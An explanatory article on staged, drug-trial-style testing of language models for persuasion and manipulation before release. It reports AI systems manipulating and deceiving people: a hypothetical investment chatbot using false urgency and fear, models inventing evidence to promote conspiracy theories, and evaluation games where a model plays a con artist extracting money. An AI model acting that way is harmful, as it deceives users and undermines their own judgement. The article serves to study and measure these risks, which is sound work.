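# Staged pre-deployment trials for persuasion and manipulation by AI systems

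## How drugs are tested in stages, and what persuasion by a chatbot means

Staged pre-deployment trials of persuasion are a proposed way to find out, before a company releases a language model, how much the model can change what people believe and do, and whether those changes harm them. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, and a chatbot is a language model that people talk to. Researchers would begin with small, cautious studies and go on to larger ones only if the early results allowed it. The pattern comes from medicine, where a company must put a new drug through a series of trials before selling it. Nobody appears to have run the whole sequence on a language model, though separate studies each resemble one part of it.

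### The four phases

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can be sold. Before testing a drug on people, the company must file animal data, manufacturing details and a study plan with the FDA. The agency then has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold, according to *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research. Three phases of human testing come before approval, and a fourth comes after it. *Phases of an investigation*, a federal regulation in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), sets out the purposes of the first three.

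In phase I, researchers give the drug to people for the first time. They raise the dose, watch for side effects and measure how long the drug stays in the body. The volunteers are usually healthy, though for a cancer drug they are patients with that cancer. The main aim is to learn what dose people can tolerate, though early signs of benefit are welcome.

Phase II trials test the drug in people who have the disease. Researchers compare a range of doses and look for evidence that the drug works and for common short-term side effects. They tend to choose patients without other illnesses, because other illnesses might obscure the drug's effect. They often measure something in the blood or on a scan instead of waiting to see who recovers.

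Phase III trials test whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the sort of people who will take it. They are larger and longer than earlier trials, enroll more typical patients, and generally measure how patients feel and function or whether they survive. After approval, phase IV studies follow the drug in wider use. They can find new uses or show that the label needs a new warning.

The FDA's guide gives these rough figures:

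| Phase | What researchers want to know | People | Usual length | Drugs that go on to the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | What the drug does in the body, and what dose is tolerable | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Whether it seems to work, and its short-term side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | Whether benefit outweighs risk in likely users | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25 to 30% |
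| IV | What else appears after approval | Several thousand | After approval | |

Multiplied together, the percentages leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase I. That fits reasonably well with another FDA publication, *22 Case Studies* (2017), which reports that roughly nine in ten drugs tested in humans never reach an application for approval. The last figure in the table may be somewhat low, since *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that roughly half of the drugs entering late-stage trials fail, mainly because of problems with safety or efficacy.

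The phases are run in order partly to limit how many people face an unknown risk. If a drug damages the liver at a moderate dose, it is far better to learn this from 40 closely watched volunteers than from 3,000 patients. Each phase also produces information that the next one needs. Without phase I, nobody would know which doses to compare in phase II, and without phase II, the designers of a large trial would be guessing at the right patients and the right dose. If they got the dose wrong, they would learn very little from a slow and expensive trial of 3,000 people.

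A drug that succeeds in one phase can still fail in the next. The FDA's case studies describe 22 products that looked promising in phase II and then disappointed in phase III, 14 of them on effectiveness, one on safety and seven on both. Roche's bitopertin, for schizophrenia, reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25% in an eight-week study of more than 320 patients. Roche then ran three trials that followed patients for a year or more, and two of them found no significant benefit. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in phase II and again in a phase III trial of more than 15,000 people, but those who took it in the phase III trial were 25% more likely to suffer a major cardiac event than those on placebo and 58% more likely to die. The agency picked these products because their results diverged, so they can't be used to estimate how often that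 happens, but it happened after large early studies as well as small ones.

The phases are less strictly sequential than their numbering suggests. Under the regulation they may overlap, and researchers sometimes merge the first two when a drug is too toxic for healthy volunteers, or shorten phase II when they already understand the drug well. The FDA has also changed how much late-stage evidence it expects. Its guide still describes two large controlled trials, but Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced while they held senior posts at the agency that one such trial plus confirmatory evidence would now normally be enough. The law had allowed this since 1997. Leaders of the European Medicines Agency have argued against making a single trial a rigid default, according to *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December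 2026 article in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader.

### What a controlled trial measures

Suppose 200 people with high blood pressure join a trial of a new tablet. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to the tablet and the other 100 to a placebo, an identical-looking tablet that contains no drug. Twelve weeks later, nurses take everyone's blood pressure. The average upper reading has fallen from 152 to 141 in the group on the drug and from 152 to 146 in the placebo group.

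The people on placebo are the *control group*. Their readings fell too, perhaps because they were seeing a nurse regularly or because people tend to join a trial when their pressure is at its worst. If the researchers had looked only at the people on the drug, they would have credited it with the full 11-point drop, but that drop was only 5 points larger than the control group's. Where a good treatment already exists, researchers often give the control group that treatment instead of a placebo.

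*Randomisation* makes the comparison fair. If patients had chosen for themselves, the more worried ones might have both asked for the drug and given up salt, and nobody could have told the two effects apart. Chance assignment spreads the worried, the old and the salt-eaters about evenly between the groups, along with traits that no researcher thought to record.

*Blinding* means that people in the trial do not know which treatment each patient is getting. A patient who knows she has the real drug may relax, and a nurse who knows it may read her measurements in the drug's favor. According to Joy's *Different Phases of Clinical Trials and What They Mean*, neither patients nor doctors usually know in phase III, but in phase I everyone often does.

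The *endpoint* is the outcome the trial is designed to measure, here the blood pressure at twelve weeks. Researchers should choose it before the trial starts, since anyone who checks twenty outcomes afterwards has a good chance of finding one that changed by luck. Blood pressure is also a *surrogate endpoint*, an early or easy measure used in place of the outcome that matters. Patients want to avoid a stroke, and doctors accept blood pressure as a substitute because it predicts strokes well. The cholesterol readings in the torcetrapib trials were also a surrogate, but they failed to predict the outcomes that mattered to patients.

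Is a drop of 5 points large? That depends partly on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures the normal spread of readings around their average. If it is 15 points in this trial, then:

effect in SDs = (difference between the group averages) ÷ (standard deviation) = 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.33

If blood pressure readings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 SD means that the average person on the drug has lower blood pressure than about 63% of the people on placebo. Expressing effects in SDs lets researchers compare results from different scales, including scales of opinion. It does not measure whether the change is worth having, because a small SD effect on deaths may matter more than a large one on headaches.

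The size of a trial determines what it can detect. With 100 people in each group, a measured drop of 5 points is compatible with a true drop of about 1 to 9 points. With 20 in each group, the same result would be compatible with no effect. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a side effect affects one user in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that a trial with 300 people on the drug will not contain a single case, and even with 3,000 the chance is 5%. This is why monitoring needs to continue after approval.

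### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A chatbot trial would test a form of influence. The usual starting point for defining it is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly from the AI company Google DeepMind. The paper defines *persuasion* as an attempt to shape a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It separates this from coercion, which works through threats or other incentives too strong to resist, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of somebody's circumstances. Some writers use "persuasion" more broadly, to include force, and others keep it for honest argument. Here it means any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether the means are good or bad.

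*Rational persuasion* works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Simon (2026) tests for it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* by asking whether the person can inspect the reasons and reject them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that builds on the 2024 definitions, adds that the persuader should be open about their goals. The listener must also be able to understand the reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that someone who overwhelms a customer with technical terms she cannot follow is only pretending to reason with her.

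*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning. The 2024 paper defines a manipulative output by three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does; it works by exploiting mental shortcuts and the biases that come with them, or by misrepresenting information; and it does this in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for herself. The third condition matters because nearly all communication uses some mental shortcut. A speaker who opens with her best argument benefits from the weight people give to first impressions, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

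El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason and manipulation that counters it. A form with the expensive option already ticked bypasses reason when the customer never notices that she made a choice. Manipulation counters reason when a person consciously feels a fear or desire that pushes her against her better judgement.

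*Deception* is manipulation that creates a false belief, but much manipulation needs no falsehood. For example, a relative who truthfully says, "I'll be all alone at Christmas" may be manipulating the listener.

Many philosophical accounts hold that manipulation must be intentional and covert. The intent requirement is hard to apply to a language model, because people disagree about whether such a system intends anything. The 2024 definition of a manipulative output avoids this problem by mentioning only the output's likely effect and the means of producing it. Akbulut and colleagues bring back the word "deliberately", but in practice they count manipulative phrases in transcripts, which doesn't require deciding what the model intended.

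The line is harder to draw in a real conversation than in theory, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Appeals to emotion can also be legitimate. A doctor who describes emphysema to a smoker frightens him with something true and relevant, and it is sensible for him to take that fear into account. Anyone who counts "appeals to fear" in a chatbot's replies therefore has to decide whether to include accurate warnings.

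### The attempt and its result

Imagine that Ruth, 58, keeps £10,000 in a low-risk fund. She asks the chatbot on an investment site whether to move the money to a riskier fund, which the site openly promotes. The chatbot replies that funds like it have earned about twice as much over twenty years but have also lost a third of their value on two occasions, and that the answer depends on when she needs the money. Ruth writes that she needs it in three years for a new roof. The chatbot answers, "Most people your age have already switched. The ones who wait end up a burden on their children." It also tells her that the offer closes tonight, although there is no deadline.

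The first reply is rational persuasion, if it persuades at all, because it gives Ruth figures she can check and losses she can weigh. The second reply drops her actual problem, the roof, and instead uses pressure to conform, fear about old age and false urgency. The invented deadline is also deception. All three tactics are among the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues use. The other five are appeals to guilt, maligning other people, false promises, making a person doubt her surroundings, and making her doubt her own perception.

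Suppose that Ruth closes the window and leaves her money where it is. She has lost nothing, but on most philosophical accounts the chatbot has still wronged her, because it tried to get round her judgement instead of addressing it. This is *process harm*, the wrong done by the manipulative attempt itself. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds, as when Ruth switches, the market drops, and in three years she cannot pay the roofer. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm, as it would if she had switched after the first, honest reply and then lost a third of her savings. If the second reply had persuaded her and the fund had gone up, she would still have been manipulated, even though she was richer.

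Even within Google DeepMind, definitions differ on whether harmful manipulation requires a bad outcome. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's post presenting the work of Akbulut and colleagues, describes it as tricking people into harmful choices. For Akbulut and colleagues, the attempt is enough. The choice of definition affects what testers have to look for. El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on the process, partly because outcomes depend so heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Testers can also observe a model's behaviour before release, when they cannot yet observe what later happens to its users.

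Two measurements correspond to the two harms. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. If Ruth's chatbot gives 1,000 replies and 80 of them contain at least one of the eight cues, its propensity is 8%. The figure depends on the instructions as much as on the model, because a chatbot told to frighten customers will do so more often than one told only to promote a fund. Measuring propensity requires transcripts and a judge, which can be a person or a second language model.

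*Efficacy* is how much a model changes beliefs or behaviour in a controlled study, and it can be measured with a randomised trial, as in drug testing. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred savers either to talk to the chatbot or to read a few printed cards in favour of the same fund. Everyone then divides an imaginary £1,000 between the two funds. If the chatbot group puts 48% into the risky fund on average and the card group 43%, the effect is 5 percentage points, or 0.2 SD if the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Because the cards also argue for the risky fund, the effect is only how much more the conversation persuades people than the cards do. It would probably be larger if the comparison group had read nothing.

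Efficacy in this sense does not distinguish between good and bad means of persuasion. Some of those 5 points may come from savers who learned about twenty years of returns and sensibly changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy for this reason, and they treat it as a proxy for outcome harm, since no ethical study could let people lose their real savings. Propensity cannot substitute for efficacy, because a model may use many manipulative cues without persuading people, and the same team found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success. High efficacy, which a drug company hopes for, may be a danger sign to someone worried about manipulation.

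Interest in measuring AI persuasion has grown because models have become good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that models out-persuade even champion debaters in text conversations, but tie with them when held to human speed and message length. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that this advantage extends beyond the laboratory. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks in its models, and the European Union's AI Act forbids certain manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

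## The case for staged human trials before release

People who favour human trials argue that manipulation depends on the listener as well as the chatbot. If a chatbot warns two savers that they will end up a burden on their children, one may move her money that evening while the other laughs and closes the window. Nobody could predict that difference from the chatbot's words alone. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that it happens between two parties. A benchmark, or standard set of tests for a model, therefore captures only the model's half of it. Testers can replace the person with a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the listener, but this helps only to the extent that the simulation reacts as people do.

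In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about her team's research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen says that an AI system's influence depends on who the user is, how long the interaction lasts and where a company deploys the system. She lists five ways of measuring it, from least to most demanding: tests of whether a model refuses to influence people, automated conversations with simulated users, attacks by expert testers, analysis of chat logs after release, and randomised trials with people. Companies mostly use the first two because they can run them regularly. Gausen thinks these two give valuable information about the model, but her team regards randomised trials as the "gold standard" for measuring effects on people.

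Suppose heavy users of a companion chatbot turn out to be lonelier than light users. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out, and no quantity of chat logs will settle which. Researchers can separate the two explanations in a trial by randomly assigning people to heavy or light use.

Gausen's team has studied nearly 100,000 people in such trials. In one project, 16,000 people played games in which they had a reason to keep information from any partner who was an AI. Gausen reports that the models were better than humans at getting that information. In another project, with 77,000 people, the team found that the leading models had persuasive effects of 12 to 16 percentage points. They also found that extra training could make small, open models as persuasive as the leading ones, so testers can't assume that a small model is a weak persuader.

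The best evidence for following people over time comes from a month-long trial, led by Hannah Kirk, of 3,500 people. The trial used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, to create versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Emotional conversations lifted people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Over the month, people sought the AI's company more while enjoying it less. A one-afternoon trial would have shown only the improved mood. People also grew most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions, which testing only the two extremes would not have revealed.

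### Why test before the sale

A company could run a randomised trial as easily after release as before. The argument for running it before release comes mainly from people who write about regulation, and one of their examples is a sore throat medicine sold in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of the medicine, a liquid form of sulfanilamide, but didn't test whether it was toxic before selling it. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

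*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, describes how Congress came to require clinical trials of whether new drugs work. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse and no power to check whether the drug worked. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, a 1962 law extended the review period to 180 days and added clinical trials of effectiveness.

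Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system approval regulation. The company has to test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The system also changes how companies behave long before any decision. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would have settled for, so the company tests more. The company also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its next product will need approval too. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months would need its next approval much sooner than a drug company would.

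The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because an untested model can stay on sale if the regulator has to prove harm, but must stay off the market until it is tested if the company has to prove safety. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, says the FDA has much more power over a company before a drug goes on sale than afterwards. It contrasts the FDA's approach with red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. AI companies generally choose their own methods and measures for red teaming, and outsiders see little of it.

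Several groups have turned this reasoning into recommendations. The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, calls for an approval gate with outside audits, "shifting the burden of proof to developers". The institute's briefing *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), published two months earlier, also recommended that developers release models in stages. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government might have future models proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that followed rejected a mandatory system, but an article in Just Security argues that such a system could build on the order's planned government benchmark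 of dangerous capabilities.

None of this was about persuasion in particular. Hassett was talking about cyberattacks, *Certified Safe* borrows mostly from aircraft certification, and *Safe before sale* looks mainly at high-risk medical devices. These writers make a good case for requiring some check before release, but they leave open which trials a company should have to pass. AI Now, however, thinks FDA-style review suits a specific application better than a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that advanced AI meets the preconditions for approval regulation.

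### Registering trials in advance

A regulator that relies on a company's trials needs to know about all of them. In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the US government website where researchers list medical trials. Before release, companies would have to register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects. A high-risk system could go on sale only if it met safety and trust thresholds set in advance. Hill suggests small pilots, simulations and longer studies, and says they need not cost as much or last as long as drug trials. The proposal is one page long and does not say what the thresholds would be or who would set them.

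Registration is meant to prevent selective reporting. A company that tests its model for manipulation may be tempted to withhold a trial in which the model had a large effect, whereas a drug company may be tempted to withhold one in which its drug did nothing.

Suppose a new model is more persuasive than the old one by 0.15 standard deviations, and the developer runs a trial with 200 people on each model. Only about a third of such trials would reach statistical significance, the usual standard for treating a result as more than luck. If the developer runs three trials, there is a 97% chance that at least one will show no significant difference. The developer could then publish only that one, without reporting any false numbers.

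Registration makes selective reporting visible. Before the first person takes part, the researchers file a dated public entry that gives the number of participants, the comparison group, the main endpoint and the planned analysis. If a developer registers three trials and publishes one, anyone can see that two are missing and ask about them, though the developer can still withhold the results. Readers can also see if the developer promised to measure beliefs after a month and then reported them after five minutes.

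Some persuasion researchers already register their experiments in advance voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues did so for all four of theirs. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of how chatbots respond when a user says goodbye, also used preregistered experiments. These registrations provide no information about trials that companies run privately.

A registry also does little if nobody has to run a trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for the evidence behind every AI medical device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had evaluated outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Most of the devices had reached the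 market by a route that requires only "substantial equivalence" to an older device. A missing public trial doesn't show that a device is bad, and some of the 34 trials may have been unfinished. Still, Hill's registry would probably fill slowly if it were optional.

### Phased testing of AI in hospitals

Medical researchers have already adapted the four phases to software. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a framework that Jacqueline You, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and three colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. In phase 1, a hospital runs the AI on old records or in "silent mode", where it makes predictions that no doctor or patient sees. In phase 2, the AI runs on live data, still mostly hidden from doctors and patients, while the team checks its accuracy and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.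 In phase 3, several clinics use it, and researchers compare it with standard care. For example, Stanford and Mass General Brigham piloted software that drafts notes from doctor-patient conversations, and compared the drafts with notes written by clinicians. Phase 4 is continuous monitoring.

Other groups have also proposed evaluating AI in stages. *Artificial intelligence under scrutiny* describes a 2023 four-phase framework by experts in a focus group set up by the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. *From scanner to scalpel* takes a five-stage scheme for new surgical techniques and adapts it to AI in radiology and neurosurgery.

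These schemes exist because software that does well in development can do badly on a ward. More than half of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which is supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

A hospital can test a sepsis warning system in silent mode, where staff don't see the warnings, by checking them against what later happened to the patients. Persuasion trials can't copy this stage, because a chatbot can't persuade anyone if nobody reads its messages. Even the first study of whether a model can change minds has to expose people to its attempts, so the early stages have to limit harm in some other way, such as by using low-stakes topics.

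### A worked protocol

The table illustrates a full sequence of trials that a developer might run before replacing its current chatbot with a new model. No regulator or company has adopted this sequence, and the figures are only examples.

| Stage | Question | Participants | Comparator | Endpoint | Rule for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Automated screening | How often does the model use manipulative cues, with and without instructions to do so? | None; simulated persuadees | Current model | Share of replies with at least one cue | Without instructions, no more cues than the current model |
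| 1. First human study | Does taking part upset people, and does a debriefing undo the effect? | 40 informed adults, on trivial or made-up topics | Chat on a neutral subject | Distress, withdrawals, beliefs after debriefing | No serious adverse event; beliefs return close to where they began |
| 2. Controlled trial | How far does the model move beliefs and choices? | 600 adults per arm | Current model; printed cards | Belief on a 0 to 100 scale; a choice with a little real money | Extra effect over the current model is below 0.2 SD, even at the top of the 95% interval |
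| 3. Long trial | What happens over weeks of ordinary use? | 6,000 adults in four countries, for six weeks | Current model | Beliefs, choices, well-being and attachment, a month after the end | Same limit met in every country, and no serious harm that the model probably caused; then release |
| 4. Monitoring | Which harms did the trials miss? | All users | Users who don't have the new model yet | Reports of harm; samples of chat logs | Stay on sale unless reports pass a rate fixed in advance |

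Stage 0 costs little and puts nobody at risk. Gausen's refusal tests and simulated conversations belong in this stage, as do benchmarks such as DarkBench, which tests models for manipulative design tricks. If the new model frightens simulated savers without being told to, the developer can retrain it before any real saver uses it. A model that scores well still has to go through stage 1, because how often a model uses manipulative cues is a poor guide to whether they work.

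In stage 1, the researchers tell 40 adults that the chatbot will try to persuade them. It might argue that an imaginary island should have a green flag instead of a blue one. The warning may well put people on their guard, so this stage reveals little about how persuasive the model is. The researchers are looking for problems, such as a volunteer who becomes upset or still believes an invented fact after they correct it. With 40 people, they will find only common problems.

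*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* comes fairly close to this stage. The researchers asked 1,186 American adults to imagine using a companion app from an invented company. Each person read a short exchange in which a user said he was leaving and the AI gave either a control reply or one of five manipulative ones, such as putting emotional pressure on the user to respond. The participants then said how manipulative the reply seemed and whether they would stop using the app. The risk was about as low as in stage 1, but the study was much larger, with around 200 people per reply. It measured what people thought of a manipulative message sent to someone else, not whether the message would have kept them in the app.

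Most existing research fits in Stage 2, including the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues. The choice of comparator determines what such a trial can show. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI persuaders with human persuaders and with an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The comparison with neutral chat measures the full effect of an attempt to persuade. The comparison with humans shows whether the AI adds to the danger that people already pose, but only if the humans write their own messages, so the team disabled copying and pasting. For a decision about release, the developer's current model is the most useful comparator, because that comparison shows what would change if the new model replaced it.

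The rule for leaving stage 2 quantifies the burden of proof. With 600 people on each model, the 95% interval extends about 0.11 SD on either side of the measured difference, so the new model passes if it measures less than about 0.09 SD more persuasive than the old one. With only 100 people on each, the interval extends about 0.28 SD, and the new model passes only if it measures at least 0.08 SD *less* persuasive than the old one. A developer that runs a small trial therefore weakens its own case. Under the more familiar test of "no significant difference", small trials would help the developer, as in the example of the three trials.

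An obvious weakness of the rule is that efficacy measures don't distinguish between good facts and scare tactics, so someone would have to read the transcripts before deciding what a failure meant.

Stage 3 resembles Kirk's month-long trial, although she varied a trait deliberately and was not testing a product for release. The table specifies four countries because Akbulut and colleagues found that results from one region may not hold in another. Of the 6,000 participants, 3,000 would use the new model, too few to reliably reveal a serious harm that affects one user in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 people would be harmed among 100 million users.

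That is the reason for stage 4. If the developer gives the new model to some users a few weeks before others, the users still waiting serve as a comparison group. Choosing the early users at random would make the comparison fair. The developer can also analyze chat logs at this stage, which is Gausen's fourth method. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends giving users an easy way to report serious risks, and adopting rules that would compel companies to restrict or withdraw a harmful model.

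No developer appears to have run these stages as a single programme. Google DeepMind has probably come closest. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how far it moved people's beliefs and choices, and the company published some of the results in the model card, the document released with the model. That work covers much of stage 2 and some of stage 0, but people made their choices straight after talking to the model rather than after weeks of ordinary use. The AI Security Institute has run trials that resemble stages 2 and 3, but it is a government research body and has no chatbot of its own to release.

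## Two rival proposals: automated tests with safeguards, and measurement in ordinary use

A developer that followed this protocol would need thousands of volunteers and many months, and might have a newer model ready before the results came in. Two other proposals would rely less on human trials. One relies on automated tests and safeguards built into the model. The other would focus on measuring what happens in ordinary use, on the grounds that a persuasive chatbot does little harm if hardly anyone listens to it.

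### One model plays the victim

In MakeMePay, a test that OpenAI developed, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to cheat another language model out of money. The other model, the simulated persuadee, plays a "mark" who has an imaginary $100. The UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay* describes a version that works with models from any developer.

The tester instructs one model, the con artist, to get money out of the other, the mark, which is told to be more or less careful with its $100. The two models then exchange messages for up to 15 turns by default. To pay, the mark writes the amount in a form that a program can pick out of the reply. The program reruns the whole conversation from the start, 20 times by default, and reports how often the mark paid anything and how much it paid in total.

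The result depends heavily on which mark the tester chooses. The standard one is careful with money but not especially suspicious. The guarded one is warned that the other party will try to deceive it and told not to pay for any reason. The generous one has the goal of giving its money away as soon as possible. A con artist that gets $60 from the generous mark has therefore shown almost no skill at manipulation, while getting even $5 from the guarded one would be worrying.

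MakeMeSay replaces the money with a secret word. According to TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2023 and OpenAI later adapted it for its o1 models. The model under test receives a codeword, such as "umbrella", and has 30 turns to make another model say it. It might chat about a holiday in Manchester and ask what to pack. It wins if the other model says the codeword without noticing that this was the aim. A third model judges whether it noticed. The model under test loses if the codeword never comes up or the other model works it out, and it breaks the rules if it says the codeword first. Rare words make the game harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *MakeMeSay* reports a short run of 20 games in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won seven, failed in six, broke the rules in four and aroused suspicion in three.

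Tests like these are easy to repeat. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran both on the same fifteen models, with 250 attempts per model at MakeMePay and 50 codewords at MakeMeSay. The MakeMePay runs included 3,750 attempted frauds and needed no human volunteers. When the team split each test's items into random halves, the two halves gave nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.97 for both tests. Using a different judge hardly changed the MakeMeSay ranking.

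Automated tests can also cover manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. Researchers can test some manipulation on human participants. In the 2026 study *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a chatbot was instructed to do anything in its power to extract an imaginary $100 from participants. But it would be unethical to have a chatbot really try to recruit volunteers to a terrorist group.

A simulated target has no real money at stake, though, and may hand over imaginary money for reasons that would never persuade a person. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a post from the research group FAR.AI, accepts this objection and concludes that testers should stop trying to measure success. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, measures propensity, meaning whether a model will *try* to persuade someone of something harmful. This requires no theory of how listeners react.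 On the worst topics, even a low success rate could do serious damage, so a developer has reason to act on the attempt alone.

Counting attempts also shows whether a model scored low because it refused or because it persuaded poorly. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from 2026, refused every MakeMeSay game that Dementaviciute and colleagues set it, and nearly every MakeMePay conversation. They score a refusal as zero, so it came near the bottom on both, but it was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument. In another test, models had to convince a simulated persuadee of a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time, but when it defended the claim, it succeeded in 91% of cases, compared with 63% for the median model.

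A low score on a manipulation test may mean that the model can't manipulate people or that it refuses to. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to know how the product will affect its users, since the refusals are part of the product. But it matters a great deal if users can get around the refusals. The choice of test also matters, because the nine automated methods in the comparison agreed only weakly on which models were most persuasive.

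### Do safeguards protect real people?

The best evidence on safeguards comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), which reports a trial on people. The researchers recruited 3,996 American adults for four experiments. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each one to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. After a text conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes, everyone rated the theory again.

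In one extreme case, a participant's rating of the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for it. The table gives the average changes in points, with 95% intervals in brackets, for six of the seven versions of the chatbot.

| Experiment | Model and instructions | People | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
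|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, safeguards removed; may invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o; may invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o; must be accurate | 818 | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6; may invent evidence | 1,272 over four models | 23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 17.1 (12.8 to 21.4) | 40.7% |
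| 4 | Grok 4; may invent evidence | as above | 20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 18.5 (14.1 to 22.9) | 82.1% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro; may invent evidence | as above | 16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 25.3 (19.4 to 31.1) | 88.6% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one, and people rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. But refutation produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. The safeguards in the standard GPT-4o made no detectable difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

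The rises in those two experiments were 1.19 and 1.03 standard deviations. They look enormous partly because the researchers had excluded everyone with a firm opinion, so the standard deviation of the starting beliefs was only about 11 points. In a group that included believers and sceptics, it might have been 28, and the same 13.6-point rise would then be about 0.5 standard deviations. Firm believers and sceptics might also have moved less.

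In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about 60%, to 0.38 SD, while its effect when refuting them stayed roughly the same, at 0.92 SD. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it drifted into arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's effect without the instruction.

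It could still mislead, because true statements can add up to a false impression. A chatbot might say that the CIA once drugged people without their knowledge, which is true and would pass a fact-check, and leave the listener to conclude that the government is drugging everyone now.

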